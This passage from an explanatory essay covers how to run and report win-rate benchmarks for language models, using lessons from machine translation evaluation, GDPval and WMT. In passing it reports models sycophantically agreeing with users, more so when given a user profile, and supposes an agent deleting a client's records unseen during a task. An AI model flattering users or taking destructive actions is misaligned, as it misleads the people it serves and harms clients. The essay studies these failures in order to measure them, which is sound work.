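A benchmark that reproduced Chatbot Arena's votes perfectly would also reproduce the voters' dislike of refusals.

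### Behaviour that a single answer doesn't show

Suppose two users in the same position ask a model for advice about a job offer. One wants to accept it and the other wants to decline it, and the model tells each of them that they are right. Each answer could be rated better than the one it is compared with, and only someone who read the model's two answers together would see that they conflict.

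Information about the user can also change a model's behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models a fixed set of messages designed to invite agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A benchmark that sends each request without a profile would not measure this effect.

When an AI agent carries out a long task, the finished product may not show how the agent made it. Two agents could hand in equally good spreadsheets even though one had deleted a client's records along the way. GDPval's graders, for example, see only the deliverables. A translation system just produces a text, so translation research has had little reason to study how a system behaves while it works.

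Rare failures are a problem in both fields, but they can do more harm when the system is a general-purpose model. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand requests, there is a 45 per cent chance that it gives none on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. If it does give one and loses that comparison, its win rate falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### What comparison with a person can show

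Absolute scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison. If a model meets 65 per cent of the requirements on a list, readers can't tell whether that is poor unless they know how a competent person would do. Cheng and colleagues needed human answers to show that models were too agreeable. Across 11 models, they found that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

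A blind comparison with professional work also addresses a practical question, which is whether a client would do as well with the model's version. Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours and checking a model's attempt takes one. If the attempt is usable 47.6 per cent of the time, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on GDPval, trying the model first takes

1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours on average

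Patwardhan and colleagues made more detailed calculations of this kind and found that models could save time and money. The saving depends on the professional noticing bad attempts, since one missed error could cost more than the saved hours are worth.

GDPval's graders also explained their choices, which provides some of the information that a verdict alone leaves out. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. A checklist might have missed some of these reasons. The graders' judgements are good evidence about finished professional work, but much weaker evidence about refusals or behaviour over time, which they weren't asked to assess.

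The next table sorts the main lessons from translation by how far they apply to win rates.

| Lesson from translation | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers lose points for differing from the reference | Not at all | A judge can prefer an answer that has nothing in common with the anchor's |
| Scores fall as systems improve beyond the reference | Not at all | Win rates keep rising, though in smaller and smaller steps |
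| Mistakes in the reference distort scores | Partly | They usually give easy wins instead of costing points |
| Scoring without a reference can work well | Partly | It works best where a judge has something to check the answer against |
| Marking errors by type shows what went wrong | Partly | Judges can mark false or dangerous claims, but may not agree on what counts as an error of taste |
| More annotators make scores more accurate | Partly | They reduce random error, but people may really want different answers |
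| Comparison with people needs a competent human reference | Partly | It holds for professional work, but many everyday requests have no obvious expert |
| Judges without enough expertise or context miss serious errors | Fully | A judge can't penalise a mistake that it doesn't notice |
| High agreement across a wide range of systems says little about close rivals | Fully | The statistics are the same for any score |
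| Tuning a system to a score inflates the score | Fully | Training and selection can exploit any judge's mistakes |

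## How should a win rate against a reference be run and reported?

Researchers often know how scores against references mislead but still report them badly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined how 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020 compared translation systems. Of these papers, 98.8 per cent used BLEU, and 74.3 per cent relied on it alone, without a second metric or a human evaluation. The share relying on BLEU alone reached 82.1 per cent in 2019 and 2020, although researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade.

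Significance tests, which check whether chance alone could explain a difference, appeared in 65 per cent of papers at their peak in 2011 and became much rarer after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 per cent of papers compared their scores with ones copied from earlier work. Copying is risky because BLEU depends on how the software splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues scored the same Japanese–English output after several common kinds of processing and got BLEU scores from 25.5 to 27.8. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4 per cent) relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, used neither significance tests nor the standard scoring tool, and compared systems that used different data.

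Marie and colleagues suggest giving a paper one point each for using human evaluation or a metric better than BLEU, testing for statistical significance, reporting comparable scores, and using the same data for all systems. By that measure, evaluations got worse over the decade they studied. Two thirds of the 2025 papers that Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed had no human evaluation, so the problem probably persists.

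The same four points apply to win rates. For example, a copied win rate may come from a different judge or tie rule. But a claim about people or about a fixed anchor needs further checks.

### Define the claim

A claim that a model does a job as well as a professional needs a human reference, but a developer who only wants to choose between two models can compare them directly. A claim of parity with professionals should also name the tasks, the people who wrote the reference answers, the judge and the tie rule. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) adds that parity on one test set "does not automatically generalize to other domains or language pairs", the kind of limit that headlines tend to omit.

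A claim of equality also needs a margin, chosen before the test. Microsoft counted any non-significant difference as parity, a rule that is easy to meet with a small sample. A stricter rule would accept parity only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate lies between 45 and 55 per cent. If 15 per cent of comparisons are ties, the interval from a 200-item test extends about 6 points either way, which is too wide to meet this rule. With 900 items, a model that equals the reference would pass about 80 per cent of the time.

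### Audit the references

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, compared the output of Microsoft's system with two professional translations, A and B. A bilingual researcher marked errors in each version of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The researcher found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences, 81 of A's and 103 of B's. The agency behind B had edited it heavily to make the English fluent. B left out words that carried meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 22 for A.

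The choice of human translation affected the verdict on the machine. When professional translators judged the accuracy of whole documents, the machine won 37 per cent of comparisons with translation A and tied 11 per cent. Against translation B, it won 41 per cent and tied 9 per cent. The human lead was statistically significant only against A. The difference between these two results could be chance, but judges who compared the human translations directly preferred A for accuracy in 64 per cent of cases and B in 27 per cent. Läubli and colleagues therefore advise against editing references heavily for fluency. They also recommend using source texts that are not themselves translations.

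For a win rate, the auditors should check all the references, or a random sample of them, before they see any verdicts. If they check only items that the reference lost, they will find faults only there, and removing those items will lower the model's score. OpenAI's summarisation team, for example, examined 20 heavy losses and found faults in the news highlights, but that sample could not establish how common the faults were.

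### Score a second person

A win-rate test compares a model's answers with the reference answers, so researchers need another professional to answer the same requests. They should score that professional's answers against the reference the same way they score the model's.

In Läubli and colleagues' results, professional translation A had a win rate of 68.5 per cent against professional translation B for accuracy on whole documents, counting each tie as half a win. If a machine had scored the same against B, its developers might have announced that it was better than people, when it had only matched another professional.

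The judges shouldn't know which answers are human. Läubli and colleagues randomised the order of the texts and which translation appeared on the left. For chatbots, researchers also need to remove names and standardise formatting where they can, since GDPval's graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style.

### Choose judges who can see the difference

In another experiment, Läubli and colleagues had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank the same translations. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's system, while the researchers' rankings showed no significant difference. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25 among the professionals and 0.13 among the researchers. Five people are too few to settle how much expertise matters in general, but Google's larger comparison of professionals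 and crowd workers had a similar result.

The researchers also recommend judging whole documents and scoring fluency separately from accuracy. For chatbots, a comparable approach is to ask judges for separate verdicts on correctness and presentation, so that they don't overlook a wrong answer because its layout is attractive. Judges also need the original material. For its 2026 contest, WMT planned to have annotators judge translations of speech against the original video, which avoids the faulty transcripts that had distorted its 2024 scores.

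Some judges don't read carefully. To catch them, Läubli and colleagues scrambled the words in one of the two translations in a few comparisons, and replaced a judge who did badly on these. Kocmi and colleagues dropped such checks from WMT in 2025 because they were expensive and unreliable. Instead, all annotators for a language completed the same task, which let the organisers measure how strict and consistent each person was.

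### Choose an anchor for the comparison

If a researcher has modified a training method, the natural anchor is a model trained with the original method. For ranking a larger group of models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor from the middle of the group. Their results suggest that the choice of anchor matters at least as much as the choice of judge. When they compared every pair of models, the best and worst of five judges differed by 0.18 in Kendall's tau with the human ranking. Changing only the anchor shifted tau by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

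A small trial can rule out bad anchors. With only ten prompts and as few as three models, the researchers could estimate how often each anchor would separate two models. These estimates correlated at 0.86 or higher with results from the full benchmark, and the strongest and weakest models consistently ranked as the least useful anchors.

Using two or three anchors requires more comparisons but can reveal circular preferences. If model A leads against one anchor and model B leads against another, the report should give both results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

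### Check the judge on the current models

Researchers need new human judgments on a sample of the comparisons they report, because an automatic judge's past agreement with people is weak evidence of how well it can rank current models that are close in quality. If the researchers make a claim about how a model compares with people, the sample should include pairs of human and model answers.

The direction of a judge's disagreements with people matters more than their overall rate. Suppose the judge and people agree on 160 of 200 comparisons, or 80 per cent, and none are ties. If the judge favours the model in 20 of the other 40 and the reference in 20, the errors cancel out. If it favours the model in 30 and the reference in 10, it raises the model's win rate by (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points.

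Researchers can also use the human sample to correct the automatic score, as Gao and colleagues proposed. On six WMT datasets, they found that comparing two systems on the same passages was generally more efficient than using different passages for each. A benchmark with a fixed set of prompts already allows this pairing, but researchers lose the advantage if they publish only each model's total score.

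### Report counts, intervals and informative items

The size of a gap is a poor guide to whether it is reliable. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a system's output with the same word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the drop was not statistically significant because it all came from one sentence.

For a win rate, the basic information is the number of wins, ties and losses. If w is the share of wins, t the share of ties and r the win rate with half credit for ties, the 95 per cent margin over n independent items is

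margin = 1.96 × √((w + t/4 − r²) / n)

Several verdicts on the same item aren't independent. If each item has m verdicts, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then N verdicts in total give only about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

A report comparing two models should also give the number of items on which their verdicts against the anchor differ. Suppose one model leads by 2.5 points on 500 items, but their verdicts differ on only 200. If the leader did better on 110 of those and worse on 90, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

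WMT's method for showing which differences are reliable also works for longer lists of models. The organisers sort systems by average human score, then test the differences between them. Each system gets a range of possible ranks, which stops short of the nearest system above that is significantly better and the nearest below that is significantly worse. In English–Korean in 2025, the human reference, Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had average penalties of 1.9, 2.5 and 2.7 points. All three got the range 1–3, so it is fair to say they shared first place.

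WMT then groups systems with overlapping ranges into clusters, but a cluster can contain systems that differ significantly. In English–Ukrainian, one cluster ran from 4th to 16th place because each range overlapped with another. It included both GemTrans, in 5th, and GPT-4.1, in 6th, although GemTrans was significantly better. The ranges are therefore worth publishing along with the clusters.

The number of clusters also depends on how people annotate. Popov and colleagues found that the same eight entries formed four clusters with WMT's ESA scores, five when their own professionals used ESA, and eight with their more detailed method. Two systems may share a cluster only because the evaluation wasn't sensitive enough to separate them.

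### A worked example

Suppose a developer compares a model's answers with professionals' reference answers on 500 items and announces that the model "wins 70 per cent of the time". The model had 275 wins, 75 ties and 150 losses, so its win rate is 55 per cent if ties don't count, 62.5 per cent if each tie counts as half a win, and 70 per cent if each tie counts as a win. An audit then finds serious errors in 100 of the reference answers.

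| References | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate (half credit for ties) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 275 | 75 | 150 | 62.5% | 58.6–66.4% |
| 100 with serious errors | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90.0% | 85.0–95.0% |
| 400 sound | 190 | 65 | 145 | 55.6% | 51.2–60.1% |

More than half of the model's margin above a 50 per cent win rate came from faulty references. The next table shows which claims the developer can still make.

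| Claim | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The judge preferred the model to this set of references | Yes | Wins outnumber losses by 275 to 150, whatever the tie rule |
| The judge preferred the model to the sound references | Yes, narrowly | The interval starts just above 50% |
| The model wins 70% of the time | No | The figure includes ties |
| The model beats sound references more than half the time | No | It wins 47.5% of those comparisons outright |
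| The model is better than professionals | Not shown | The test had one set of human answers and an unchecked judge |

Suppose the developer then scores a second professional, who gets 54 per cent on the 400 sound items. The model leads this person by 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 6.3 points if the two sets of results are unrelated. The model could be slightly worse than the second professional or clearly better, so the test supports neither superiority nor parity within 5 points.

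Bias in the judge could also explain the remaining lead over the sound references. If an automatic judge picks the machine-written answer on one item in ten regardless of quality, a true win rate of 50.7 per cent becomes 0.9 × 50.7 + 10, or 55.6 per cent. People would need to judge a few hundred comparisons to detect a bias of that size.

### Retire the test when it stops separating models

By 2025 many systems were doing well on WMT's usual texts, so the organisers chose harder ones. They selected documents by estimated difficulty and limited the English news to opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. They had too few literary texts to select this way, and those texts turned out to be the easiest, although this may be partly because annotators who look for errors can miss dull writing.

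People then scored only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. This saves money because people learn little from similar translations about which system is better. But hard texts chosen for disagreement aren't typical of everyday work, so a benchmark built this way is better for ranking models than for estimating how often a client would be satisfied. A developer who wants to do both also needs a representative sample.

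It helps to decide in advance when to retire a test, for example when the leading models' win rates pass 85 per cent or too few items distinguish those models. Running the old and new tests side by side for at least one generation of models lets readers relate scores on one to scores on the other. The anchor may need replacing at the same time.

### How recent reports compare

The 2025 GDPval paper does well on most of these steps, including reviewing tasks, choosing judges and measuring their agreement. The main gap is that readers can't tell from the scores how often an ordinary professional would match or beat the one who wrote the anchor.

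OpenAI's April 2026 table for GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret because it combines wins and ties in one figure, 84.9 per cent, and the margin of error is uncertain. If OpenAI used the 2025 design, with nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, and all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the margin would be 1.6 points. If verdicts on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,980 would be equivalent to about 580 independent verdicts, and the margin would be 2.9 points, which is larger than GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4.

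OpenAI's later switch to GDPval-AA ratings was a reasonable way to retire a nearly saturated test, and readers can use GPT-5.5, which has a result on both scales, to connect the two. But a higher GDPval-AA rating can't support a new claim about professionals.

WMT's human scores didn't confirm most of Shy-hunyuan-MT's first places in the automatic ranking, but they do support the more modest claim that it was the best of the smaller open systems in 10 language pairs.

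Papers on training methods also vary in how they run and report win rates. *RLBFF* checked its judge against Chatbot Arena's ranking and replaced the judge. *SP^2DPO* states its tie rule, which makes its win rate easier to compare with others. Neither paper needs a human reference unless it makes a claim about how the resulting models compare with people.
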